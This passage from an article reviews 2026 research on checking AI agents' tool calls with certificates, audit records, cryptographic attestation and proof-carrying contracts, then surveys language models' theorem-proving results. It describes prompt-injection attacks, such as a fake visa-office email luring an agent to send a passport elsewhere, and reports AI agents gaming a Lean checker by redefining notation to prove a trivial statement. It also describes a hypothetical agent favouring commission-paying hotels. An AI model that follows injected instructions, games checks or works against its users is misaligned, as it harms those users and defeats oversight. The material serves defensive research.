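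In the attacks on the verifiers, 15 per cent of 1,500 attempts got past the gate before Zhang and colleagues added four fixes, and none did afterwards. The fixes were aimed at the attacks in the test, so this result is good evidence that they work but weaker evidence about attacks nobody has tried. When the researchers removed one fix, all 100 attempts in the category it covered succeeded. In a separate test, attackers who controlled the structure of the data got past the software that reads it in 428 of 600 attempts, although they would have that much control only if the system were already compromised.

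Using several verifiers clearly helped, since 40 per cent of the attacks that relied on a false belief got through when the gate used only one. Five versions of a GPT-5.4 language model judge each allowed at least 79 per cent of unsafe actions, while the gate allowed none in the replay. This second comparison is less fair, because the replay's certificates already contained the right answer about which sources to trust, and the judges had to infer it.

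The gate let through all 60 harmless tasks in the constructed set, but in the live browser it held up 5 of 35 harmless tasks for the user's confirmation because it could not verify the web address. In another replay, software produced the certificates from the recorded data. The gate then blocked 117 actions that it had allowed when it received correct certificates, but allowed none that it had blocked with correct certificates. Delay is a minor concern, since reading the evidence took under 200 milliseconds per task and the gate's decision took a few millionths of a second.

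### Where the data came from and what the action may do

A certificate about a page does not show whether the user authorised the action that follows. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a gate with one certificate for the origin of the data and another for the authority behind the effect.

The effect certificate starts from the user's authenticated request. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a supplier up to 30 euros today. The system turns this into a capability, a limited permission that names the operation, recipient, budget and expiry time. Text from the model or an email cannot create or widen a capability. When the agent proposes a call, the system lists the call's effects and checks nine conditions, including whether the capability covers each effect, whether confidential data would leave, and whether the budget is sufficient. A payment of 30 euros to a fraudster's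 account fails because the capability names the supplier as the recipient.

For the path certificate, the system records the origin of each value as a graph. One arrow might lead from an email to an account number, and another from the account number to a payment. If there is a path from untrusted or secret data to an action that the rules mark as unsafe, the system looks for the set of arrows with the lowest total weight that it can cut to block it. Each cut must be something the software can do, such as blocking the call or replacing one of its arguments. A separate verifier rebuilds the graph and confirms that the cuts leave no such path. Li and colleagues cite proof-carrying code as the model for this division between finding an answer and checking it.

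A strict ban on such paths would also block ordinary work. Paying an invoice means using an amount from an email, so if payments count as unsafe, the path check blocks genuine payments as well as fraudulent ones. The version Li and colleagues tested can therefore restore a blocked call if the effect check accepts it. It can also apply prepared repairs without rechecking the final call, and release some low-impact calls that fail a condition. The security theorems apply fully only to a stricter version that does none of this, and the paper does not test that version.

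Even so, PACE did well in tests. Li and colleagues ran eight benchmarks with three families of models and compared PACE with existing defences on 79 measures of attack success. PACE had the lowest rate on 62, tied on 14 and did worse on three. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with hidden attacks, every attack in the worst group succeeded against an unprotected GPT model. PACE reduced the success rate to 8.1 per cent, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 73.8 to 72.1 per cent. Across the full benchmarks, task completion never fell by more than 2.92 points. On another benchmark, however, 30.8 per cent of attacks on the same model still succeeded with PACE. Attackers who adapted to the defence achieved none of 30 goals that lay outside the user's authority, compared with 21 of 30 without PACE. With so few cases, their true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4 per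 cent.

A further experiment tested the parts of the system separately on 1,167 cases. On the AgentDojo cases, each check alone stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 76.8 per cent to 13.6 with the path check and to 64.6 with the effect check. The effect check also stopped every attack on a benchmark where the path check alone let 31 per cent through. In these tests, most of the useful protection came from checking authority. On the cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing environments, the full system cut task completion from 66.7 to 33.3 per cent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of at most three points does not hold for this subset.

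The graph can also miss leaks. The system recognises a secret that the agent has copied or re-encoded in a known way, but not one that the model has paraphrased, so the graph may show no path from a paraphrased secret to the message that leaks it.

### Records of who approved what

A company may need to explain a payment its AI agent made months earlier, when the agent's software has since changed and nobody remembers the case. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a record that should remain usable after such changes and look the same whichever platform ran the agent.

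The system builds the record at five checkpoints. Before the agent acts, the system decides whether to allow the action, warn about it, block it, simulate it first or hold it for approval. It then opens the record, stores the assumptions behind the decision, waits for a person's approval if the policy requires it, and adds the outcome. Blocked actions also get a complete record.

The record names who requested the action, who owns the policy, who approved the action and who had final authority. It lists the systems and data the agent was allowed to use. It also shows whether the action's destination is public, whether the account belongs to the company or to an employee, and whether the action is reversible. Another field shows whether the approval could have stopped the action, because some platforms report events only afterwards, when an approval may come too late to prevent anything.

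Wang tested the system on 96 recorded cases, made by running 24 templates on four kinds of platform. The system chose the expected response in every case, while fixed rules did so in 58.3 per cent of cases and a simple risk score in 37.5 per cent. Outsiders cannot check these results, because Wang withholds the cases and the exact thresholds. The mean delay was 0.35 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of cases took no more than 0.72 milliseconds. These figures must leave out the time a person needs to approve an action. The platforms supplied only about half of the receipts that a complete record would contain.

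When Wang removed the part that protects records against alteration, the system made exactly the same decisions, but none of its records could pass the test for stability. Tamper-proof records help an auditor afterwards, but they did not improve the decisions in this experiment.

*Certificate of Action*, a proposal for legal work, adds the agent's reasoning to the record. It ties the decision to its reasoning context, the policy limits and the agent's authority at the moment of execution, using the signatures and trusted timestamps that already support legally recognised electronic signing. Someone who contests a decision would then know that the company had not rewritten the explanation afterwards, but the signature cannot prove that the explanation gives the cause of what the model did.

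### What signatures, hardware and cryptography establish

These records depend on cryptographic methods that establish quite different things.

| Method | What a valid certificate establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a tool's result | the holder of a key signed this result, and nobody has changed it | whether the result is true |
| Notarised web transcript | a particular server sent this response | whether the response is correct, and whether someone discarded others |
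| Hardware attestation | a particular program ran in protected hardware and produced this output | whether the program does its job well |
| Zero-knowledge proof | a hidden request satisfies an encoded policy | whether the policy is right, and whether the agent carried out that request |

Signatures are the simplest of these certificates. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call, which records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and short fingerprints (hashes) of the input and output. If the model reports five search results and the receipt shows three, the software detects the mismatch. It can also detect a call that the model invented, because no receipt exists for it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) has a similar design and provides no function for signing the model's own prose or untrusted text from a tool,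 so neither can pass as a signed fact. However, a receipt for a forged invoice is still valid, because the tool did read the invoice.

Whoever hosts an agent controls the computer it runs on, and developers have impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for profit, so the host's signature is less useful as evidence. *Proofs of Autonomy*, by Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and Martinovic, proposed tying each action to a public description of the agent and to notarised transcripts of what it had received from outside services. The host and an independent notary set up the encrypted connection to a server together, so that neither can complete it alone. The host can read the response but the notary cannot, and the notary signs a fingerprint of the exchange. The host therefore cannot invent an answer and attribute it to the model's provider.

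*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a general framework and measured the delay from notarising. For the first message of a conversation, a notarised call took 15 to 80 per cent longer than an ordinary one. By the 32nd message, when there was much more text to notarise, it took about two to eight times as long. A notarised decision by the paper's trading agent took 5.8 seconds, which is acceptable for occasional trades.

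The host can still choose which genuine answers to show. If a model recommends selling one time in ten, a host who asks it 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one "sell", and can present that answer with a valid transcript. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent someone from presenting an old transcript as new.

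Hardware attestation can show which program handled a request. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to guardrails, programs that screen an agent's inputs and outputs. The developer runs a public guardrail inside a protected area of the processor, and the private agent runs behind it. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the guardrail's code and one of the user's message and the response. The user can compare the code's fingerprint with that of the published version without seeing the agent. The check detected all 210 alterations that Jin and colleagues made to the code, the attestation or the response. Running in protected hardware made responses and screening 25 to 38 per cent slower, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

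But a guardrail can run exactly as published and still miss unsafe material. The content filter in Jin and colleagues' tests caught only 54 per cent of it, so much of the rest could reach a user with a valid attestation. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and find ways past it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as "proof of safety".

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof is a short string of numbers that would be practically impossible to produce for a false statement, not a derivation whose steps a reader can follow. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype that uses these proofs to authorise agents' requests. The agent publishes a fingerprint of its plan, then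 proves that it has a plan with that fingerprint and the right secret key, and that the plan and its private attributes satisfy the policy. A company could use this to show a bank that a payment is within an internal limit without disclosing the limit. For a small policy, the certificate was 805 bytes long and took 352 milliseconds to produce and 309 to check, with both times including program startup.

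The company might get approval for a plan to pay 30 euros and then pay 300. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that their certificate cannot rule this out, because it is created before the payment and covers only the plan. The component that pays could compute the fingerprint of the pending payment and compare it with the approved one, but that component would then become part of the trusted computing base. Their prototype also leaves out the circumstances of the request, so it would not detect a change in the account's balance between approval and payment.

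### Does such a record deserve to be called a proof?

Wang argues that the name fits because the action comes with an object that a machine can check, as a program does in proof-carrying code. The software recomputes the risk assessment and compares the policy and stored evidence with the record, so it can detect missing evidence or a later change to the policy. This is useful to someone investigating a disputed payment, and the record also includes the names of the people who approved it, which a formal proof alone would not supply.

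The argument against the name is that Wang's record does not prove that an action is safe, whereas Necula and Lee's checker accepts a program only if its safety follows from stated rules. If an employee approves a payment to a fraudster, Wang's system can produce a complete, unaltered and fully replayable record of the mistake. "Receipt" would be a more accurate name, and less likely to persuade a buyer that a harmful action could not have passed. A proof can also serve as a receipt, as the access proofs in Aura's logs had already shown.

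In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) combine formal proofs with a ledger for the outputs of AI systems. The system returns an answer with a formal proof that it complies with a published rule, and an independent checker verifies the proof. Before acting, the user records a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof and the checker's version in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The proof stays private until an audit. In one of their three working examples, the calculation of a tax bill, the proof can establish that the bill follows from the declared income and the tax rules. Avni and colleagues explicitly exclude whether the inputs are authentic and whether the formal rules are correct, so a taxpayer who signs a false declaration will still get a valid proof of the wrong bill. The ledger only makes it hard for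 the taxpayer to deny, at the audit, which declaration they used.

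## October 2026: contracts that require a proof for every tool call

The agent gates tested in spring 2026 either made their own decisions or relied on proofs completed in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) returns to Necula and Lee's division of labour. The agent must supply a formal proof with every tool call, and the gate only checks it.

The design is meant for parties who don't trust each other. Suppose a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a trip. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission, so the family and the agency sign a contract written as a formal specification. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox with open software, and can act on the outside world only through the contract's tools. The Airlock also holds the agency's fee until the agent finishes the job. Anyone may host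 the Airlock, since both parties can use hardware attestation to verify which software it is running before they sign.

### States, tool models and views

A contract describes the situation as a state containing only the facts that matter to the agreement. For the trip, these are the money committed so far, the booked hotels and their ratings, everyone who has received the traveller's passport, the status of the visa, and the time. If a rule depends on the past, the state includes the relevant history. The constraint C separates the states that comply with the contract from those that breach it.

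Each tool has a routine that does the work and a tool model that describes its possible effects. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. The model must include every intermediate state and the final state, as well as changes that other people cause in the meantime, such as a hotel cancelling a room. It may also include states that never occur, as the sound over-approximations in guaranteed safe AI do.

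The agent sees only part of the state, called its view. The family's contract, for example, hides the contents of the passport. Between the agent's calls, the gate runs control steps, in which it waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The state can change during these steps too, so they have their own model.

### Building the obligation

The obligation starts with two requirements on the state s in which the call begins:

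- there is some s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds;
- for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) holds, then C(s′) holds.

The requirement that every modelled outcome satisfies C is the core of the safety argument. The agent can't control how a hotel or a bank will respond, so the proof has to cover every response the model allows. It also has to cover intermediate states, so a payment that exceeds the budget is a breach even if a refund arrives a minute later.

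That requirement alone has a loophole. If the model contains no outcome for a call, the statement is true because there is nothing to check, just as Moon and Varshney's rule on tool calls was true of an agent that made none. Requiring at least one modelled outcome closes the loophole and also lets the contract set preconditions. For example, the tool that pays the agency has modelled outcomes only if the trip is fully arranged. Without this second requirement, the agent could prove that collecting its fee was safe before it had booked anything.

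The agent knows only its view v, not the state s, so both requirements must hold in every compliant state that would produce the same view. Suppose the company's agent can see only that the account holds between 80 and 100 euros. It can prove that a payment of 30 euros is safe, but not a payment of 90, even if the account holds 95. The agent may assume that the current state complies with the contract, because the gate has kept it compliant so far. This assumption makes some proofs very short. Downloading email doesn't affect the budget, the bookings or the passport, so if C held before the download, it still holds afterwards.

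Finally, finding and checking a proof takes time, and the state may change before the call runs. In the earlier example, a 50,000-share order with a limit of 10 million dollars had a valid proof but still exceeded the limit, because the price rose from 199 to 201 dollars after the check. Suppose the models assume that the price can rise by up to 1 dollar during each control step and by up to another dollar while the order runs. If the agent sees a price of 199 dollars, a proof that stays usable for one control step must cover a price of 201. The order could then cost 10.05 million, so no such proof exists. At 198 dollars, the cost can't exceed 10 million, and the agent can prove the order safe. The proof protects the firm only if price changes stay within the assumed limits, and real prices may rise faster.

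With an allowance of n control steps, the complete obligation is:

For all active states s and s′, if View(s) = v, C(s) holds, and s′ can be reached from s in at most n control steps, then a call from s′ has at least one modelled outcome, and C holds in every such outcome.

"Active" means the contract has started and not yet closed. The obligation is the weakest precondition from the bank-withdrawal example, applied to every state in which the call might begin. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any rule based on the same view and models must be at least as strict if it admits only safe calls.

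### From request to action

The gate repeats the following cycle while the contract is active:

1. It reads the state and publishes a numbered view.
2. The agent sends a request containing the tool, the input, the number of the view it used, the allowance n and a proof.
3. The gate confirms that the contract permits the tool and the type of input, and that no other tool call has run since that view. It then writes out the obligation and starts the checker.
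4. While the checker works, the gate continues to run control steps and publish new views.
5. If the checker accepts the proof and no more than n control steps have passed since the view, the gate runs the call and discards the proof. Otherwise, nothing runs, and the agent can correct its request or choose another action.

The gate writes the obligation itself because the agent might otherwise prove something easier. Checking that the text of the agent's statement matches the obligation would not be safe, because Lean lets users define their own notation. A submission could redefine the symbols in the obligation to mean "true" and then supply a valid proof of that. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited a Lean submission system this way. To prevent this, the researchers build the statement directly in the language of Lean's kernel, where the agent's notation has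 no effect.

The gate discards each proof after use, so an agent that has paid 30 euros needs a new proof for its next payment, based on a view that the gate published after the first payment.

Control steps don't need a new proof each time. Before the contract starts, whoever writes it must prove that a control step from any compliant state passes only through compliant states. In one of the paper's examples, a company lets an agent run cloud-computing jobs within a budget B. The constraint is b + r·h ≤ B, where b is the bill so far, r is the highest rate at which the running jobs can add to it, and h is the time needed to shut them down. This keeps enough money in reserve to cover the jobs while they are being shut down.

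Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and shutting them down takes 5 minutes. The bill must stay at or below 90 euros while the jobs run normally. If each control step lasts 10 minutes, waiting for one step could add 20 euros, so the gate can wait only if the bill is at most 70 euros. At 75 euros it must stop the jobs, and the final bill will be at most 85 euros.

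### Three nights and a visa

The family's contract has three rules that must hold at every instant:

- the family commits at most 2,000 euros to the trip, including fees;
- only the designated consulate receives the passport;
- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A language model produces the ratings from photos and reviews, using a prompt that both parties fixed when they signed. The gate holds the agency's 300-euro fee separately from the travel budget. The agency earns the fee once bookings for all three nights are confirmed and the traveller has a visa.

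Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an invented session. The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The price is within budget, but the hotel has no rating, so booking it would breach the third rule. The obligation is therefore false, and a sound checker cannot accept any proof of it. The agent asks for a rating and receives a 5. When it asks again, it receives the same 5, because the gate keeps the first answer. It then has the Hotel Aurora rated, receives an 8 and books a night there for 900 euros. The proof shows only that the recorded rating is high enough. A hotel that wrote its description to impress the language model could still get an undeserved 8.

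Next, the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to x@visa.io. The agent treats the message as genuine and requests to send the passport. Since the contract limits only who receives the passport, the obligation is to prove that this address is on the list of approved recipients. It isn't, so the gate rejects the request without having to recognise the message as an attack. The agent also can't copy the passport into another message, because it never sees the contents, and every tool that can send the passport records the recipient.

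The agent then tries to collect its fee. For this call, it must prove that the trip is complete in every state that fits the view, and remains complete during the allowed delay. The visa is still pending, so the gate refuses the call. Once the consulate has received the passport and granted the visa, the agent can prove this. The gate then releases the 300 euros without asking the family, which protects the agency from a client who refuses to pay. If the consulate had refused the visa, or 30 days had passed, the gate would have ended the contract and refunded the family.

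Suppose the contract had a different booking tool, whose model allows a hidden fee of up to 5 per cent. (In the paper's contract, the amount of a booking is a cap that already includes fees.) The agent has spent 900 euros and wants to book the other two nights for 1,050. The prices add up to 1,950 euros, but the fee could be as much as 52.50, which would bring the total to 2,002.50. The agent therefore can't prove that the booking is safe, even if this hotel never charges the fee. It could book rooms for 1,040 euros, because the total would then be at most 1,992.

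### Coverage, fidelity and adequacy

If the tool model omitted that fee, the agent could prove that the 1,050-euro booking was safe, and the family might still spend 2,002.50 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish the ways a valid proof can fail to protect the family and state the assumption needed to rule out each one. The table gives an example of how each assumption could fail for the trip.

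| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | the checker accepts only proofs of true statements | a bug in the checker lets through a false proof |
| Control | control starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls | the gate waits too long and misses the deadline |
| Execution | the gate follows its cycle and runs exactly the call that the proof is about | the proof is about the Aurora, but the gate books the Belvedere |
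| Coverage | the tool models include every state that can actually occur | the recorded spending rises to 2,002.50 euros, which the model had excluded |
| Fidelity | the state remains a correct description of the world | the hotel charges the fee, but the recorded spending stays at 1,950 euros |
| Adequacy | if the state complies and describes the world correctly, the world is safe | the contract limits room prices but not fees |

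The main compliance theorem needs only the first four assumptions. Under them, C holds at every instant from the contract's start until it closes, including during calls, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The argument goes one operation at a time, as Necula's went one instruction at a time. Suppose the state complies when a call begins. Since the checker is sound, the obligation is true. At most n control steps have passed since the agent's view, so the obligation covers the state in which the call actually begins. By coverage, the model includes every state the call reaches, and the obligation guarantees that C holds in each. The next operation therefore also begins in a compliant state.

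If fidelity and adequacy also hold, the result applies to the world as well as the recorded state. Engineers could establish both for payments, for example, by using a ledger. Before requesting an instruction from a payment provider, the gate records the most that the instruction could cost. Each charge is then at most the limit issued by the provider, which is at most the amount recorded in the ledger for that payment. Summed over all payments, actual spending therefore never exceeds the recorded total, which C keeps within the budget.

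The order of these steps matters because, if the gate recorded payments only when receipts arrived, an agent that had already spent 900 euros could make two bookings of 600 euros in quick succession. Each would appear to fit the budget, but together they would bring the total to 2,100 euros. The ledger also depends on the provider enforcing its own limits. If the provider allows charges to exceed a limit by 5 per cent, the gate must record the limit plus 5 per cent.

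A record can also become false even if nobody changes it. If a hotel confirms a room on Monday and cancels on Tuesday, a record that the room is reserved becomes false, while a record that the hotel issued a confirmation on Monday remains true. Whoever writes the contract has to decide which of these the record means, and whether that is enough to justify paying the agency.

Proving all this again for every contract would take a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules, each containing tools, their models and proofs about them. One payment module could work for contracts with different budgets. Combining modules also requires checking that each one's proofs allow for what the other does. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while a hotel booking is in progress, so the payment module must allow for charges that arrive while it is idle.

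The completion theorem covers how a standard contract ends. The gate pays the agency only if the goal held when the payment began. It terminates the contract only after a control step finds one of the agreed conditions, such as a refused visa. If the contract has a deadline, the gate starts either payment or termination by then. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will finish the job or that the bank will complete the transfer.

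### Why the agent's intentions don't matter to the theorems

None of the assumptions in the table is about what the agent wants, but coverage and fidelity can depend on what the agent does, because they concern everything that can happen while a tool runs. Suppose the agent has the family's card number and can pay a hotel without going through the gate. Fidelity fails if the ledger doesn't record the payment, and coverage fails if the ledger records it but the tool models exclude it. Engineers could add such payments to the models, but if the agent could break the budget at any moment, no call would have a valid proof.

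A seventh assumption, isolation, removes this problem. The agent may act only by sending requests to the gate, and its computation must not affect a running tool in any other way. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, anything that can happen during a call could also have happened with the agent switched off. Engineers can therefore test each tool's coverage and fidelity without an agent present, and the results apply to every agent, even a hijacked or hostile one. In practice, they would run the agent in a container or virtual machine with no access to the gate's files, memory or passwords. Its only network connection, if the contract allows one, would be to the company that runs its language model. That company would then receive everything the agent sees, so the family must decide whether to trust it with the information.

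Isolation lets engineers establish complete mediation for the machine without knowing anything about the agent. The agent's intentions still matter to the family, because an agent that looks for loopholes is more likely to find one. If the contract doesn't require the hotels to be in the same city, a hostile agent can exploit the omission with valid proofs.

### Should the gate decide for itself?

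A policy engine would also have blocked sending the passport to x@visa.io. Such engines can protect agents well without proofs. *Progent* (2025) checks each tool call and its arguments against rules that allow or forbid it. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while the agents still completed their ordinary tasks about as often. CaMeL, also from 2025, keeps planning separate from untrusted data and attaches permissions to tool use.

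Other engines take account of an agent's earlier actions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) introduced FORGE, which records the messages and results that may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret file may have influenced it. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) designed a monitor for agents that test a client's website for weaknesses. The monitor allows an action only if its target is in scope, the contract permits that type of action and doesn't separately forbid it, the total stays within budget, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient. They proved in Lean that every sequence of actions the monitor allows satisfies the contract, whatever the agent does.

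Ciliberto and colleagues object that someone must still show that an engine's rules are safe. Listing every situation in which braking or steering would make a self-driving car crash is much harder than stating that the car must not crash. With carried proofs, the parties state what must remain true and describe the tools. The gate then computes what each call must satisfy, so nobody has to write a general permission rule and prove that every call it allows is safe.

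Mistakes in such rules let attacks through. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing Progent's policies by hand as error-prone. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into verified gates, stopped almost every attack in its AgentDojo tests, but let an attacker create a calendar event because one rule was weaker than the clause it was meant to enforce. Deriving each obligation from the clause itself could prevent such errors. In another case, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address named in the user's request. The written policy didn't forbid this, and a proof-carrying contract with the same omission would have allowed it too.

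Fixed rules can also be too strict. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a rule that limits each of the three nights to 600 euros. It keeps the trip within its 2,000-euro budget, but rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which would cost only 1,900. The example understates what modern policy engines can do, because a rule that keeps a running total would accept all three bookings. The monitor that David and colleagues designed keeps such a total, and it could also handle the 5 per cent fee if the rule counted each booking at 105 per cent of its price. Whoever writes the rule would have to know about the fee, as would whoever writes a tool model.

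Carried proofs have a clearer advantage on questions that no algorithm can decide in every case, such as whether a program the agent has written will access files only inside one folder. A policy engine that always gives an answer and never allows an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. A gate that checks carried proofs can accept any program the agent proves safe, but it will also reject some safe programs because the agent won't always find a proof.

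The travel contract's rules are much simpler. Several proofs in the paper's session end with "decide", a Lean tactic for statements whose truth a program can compute. The gate could do that computation itself, as with checking a file's owner, with no risk of a proof arriving too late. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median decision time under a millisecond for FORGE on a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

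I think this favours policy engines for most everyday limits, such as budgets and lists of approved recipients. A gate can still derive the obligation from the constraint and the tool models, as in a proof-carrying contract, and then evaluate it without asking the agent for anything. The agent can then carry proofs only for obligations that the gate can't decide quickly. Policies can also make those proofs easier to produce, because once someone has proved that a policy is safe, the agent can apply that general result to obtain a proof for each call the policy allows.

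A gate that refuses safe actions makes the agent less useful, whichever method it uses. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time against a defence that only repeated the user's request in the prompt, and 0.9 per cent of the time against FORGE. But the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed with no attack present fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. A stricter policy based on information flow reduced it to 33.2 per cent. On the airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark, however, where FORGE enforced the airline's own rules and told agents why it had blocked an action, success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent.

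A gate that requires proofs could also refuse a safe action because the tool model includes outcomes that never happen, the view hides a fact that the agent needs, or the agent fails to find a proof in time. The safety theorems do not cover how often this would happen.

### What Lean has checked, and what remains untested

Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean for the contracts, obligations, proofs and the gate's program. They report that their code repository contains the formal definitions and machine-checked proofs, states the assumptions, and links the proofs to the results in the paper. The paper doesn't list which theorems Lean has checked, whereas David and colleagues mark each one.

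Lean can't prove that a payment provider enforces its limits or that a hotel honours its reservations. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before signing, the parties record how they will handle each such assumption. They might prove it from more specific conditions, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk through testing or monitoring, or accept the risk.

The paper reports no evaluation of agents working under these contracts. It says a proper test should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents can find the proofs in time, and whether they complete useful work at an acceptable cost. It also says the test must count refused calls and completed tasks as well as violations, so that a gate that rejects everything can't be scored as a success.

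## 2023 to 2026: how well language models write the specifications and the proofs

A gate that requires a proof for every call is useful only if agents can find the proofs, and it protects the family only if someone has written the right specification. Language models now write both, but a checker catches only their bad proofs. It will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement because it has nothing to compare the specification with.

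### From one theorem in five to nearly all

The first learned provers were trained on human-written proofs to predict the next step. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) collects their results in Coq, the proof assistant since renamed Rocq. In 2020, Proverbot9001 proved 19.4 per cent of 501 theorems from CompCert, a verified C compiler. Later systems that used language models proved 32 to 40 per cent of the theorems in two collections of more than 10,000 each, and one agent proved 48.3 per cent of 118 theorems from CompCert.

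Language models were still weakest at writing proofs in May 2026, when VeriContest appeared. VeriContest is a set of programming-competition problems in Rust, each with a program and a specification. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models tested, wrote a correct program on its first attempt for 92.18 per cent of the problems. When it was given the program and the specification, its proofs passed the Rust verifier Verus for only 13.95 per cent of the problems.

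By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had proofs for the whole set of 1,007 programs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, they translated the programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one in about 35 hours. The model worked as an agent that tried steps in Lean, read the error messages and revised its proof. It could submit up to 40 versions of each proof for an official check. Lean accepted 71 per cent of the proofs at the first official check, and no theorem needed more than seven.

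One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. Given 123, it moves one digit at a time from cur to res, so the pair (cur, res) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof needs an invariant for this loop, and Necula and Lee had regarded finding such invariants as the most important problem still to solve. Opus chose the condition that neither number is negative and that continuing the reversal from the current pair gives the expected answer, here 321. It then wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes.

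The rise from 14 to 100 per cent overstates how much the models improved, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt and no feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten attempts, so much of the gain comes from letting a model read the checker's error messages. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so Opus may have seen them, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

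Prices have fallen too. Earlier in the year, *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) noted that leading agents spent more than 40 dollars on each proof problem from the Putnam mathematics competition. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 17 cents per problem for a public proving service that runs a Chinese model anyone can download, and also tests the service on three sets of program-verification tasks. The table compares these results and the VeriContest run with earlier results from general models and specialised provers.

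| Task set | What the system must prove | Earlier result | 2026 result | Median time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest | 1,325 theorems about Rust programs | 13.95% (one attempt, in Verus) | 100% | 3.4 minutes | $1.20 |
| VERINA | 189 small programs correct | up to 24.3% | 99.5% | 19 minutes | $0.06 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 algorithms correct, after writing them | up to 23.4% | 100% | 49 minutes | $0.09 |
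| NTP4VC | 600 verification conditions | up to 3.0% | 97.5% | 27 minutes | $0.10 |

The VeriContest cost is a median, and the other three costs are averages that include failed attempts. Some of the shortfall from 100% comes from statements that cannot be proved as written. Eureka showed that nine of the 600 verification conditions were false and that the one unproved VERINA statement lacked a necessary precondition. These ten refutations cost 26 cents in total.

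### Where proofs are still hard to find

A system that succeeds on these sets can still fail on other programs. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, describe EasyProver, an Amazon system that settled 597 of the 600 verification conditions. They then built a harder test from 2,000 statements about Rust programs translated automatically into Lean. The translation keeps details that a mathematician would leave out, such as the possibility that a sum will not fit in 64 bits. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 52.7 per cent of them. The time limit may explain part of the shortfall, since Eureka had proved only 64 per cent of the VERINA tasks after half an hour. Some of the unproved statements may also be false, because a model wrote them.

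Large projects are harder still, because a proof about one function may depend on definitions and lemmas in many other files. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), the best system solved 26 of 43 repository-level tasks, while general coding agents solved at most three. Results in Rocq vary as widely. *RAIN* (2026) reports a success rate above 90 per cent on a project published after its models. In *ProofCoder* (2026), an agent using GPT-6 Sol proved 60 per cent of 80 lemmas from a difficult set, at an average of 18 cents and seven minutes each. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), six open-weight models had a single attempt at each theorem, and the best proved 12 per cent.

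Most tool calls create much easier proof obligations than these. Booking the Hotel Aurora, for example, requires only a few comparisons, with no loop and no invariant to invent. The VeriContest theorems are closer to the less common case where an agent must prove, before running a program it has written, that the program accesses only one folder.

None of these task sets includes a tool model, a hidden state or a view that goes out of date, so their success rates cannot be applied directly to agents. Time matters more for an agent than for a mathematician. In the cloud-computing contract, running jobs add as much as 2 euros a minute to the bill, which may therefore rise by about 7 euros during a 3.4-minute proof and by 54 euros during a 27-minute one. The obligation has to allow for that rise, so a slow prover must prove a stricter statement, which may be false. Cost matters for small transactions.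 A 1.20-dollar proof adds roughly 4 per cent to a 30-euro payment, while a 10-cent proof adds well under 1 per cent.

### Measuring whether a specification is faithful

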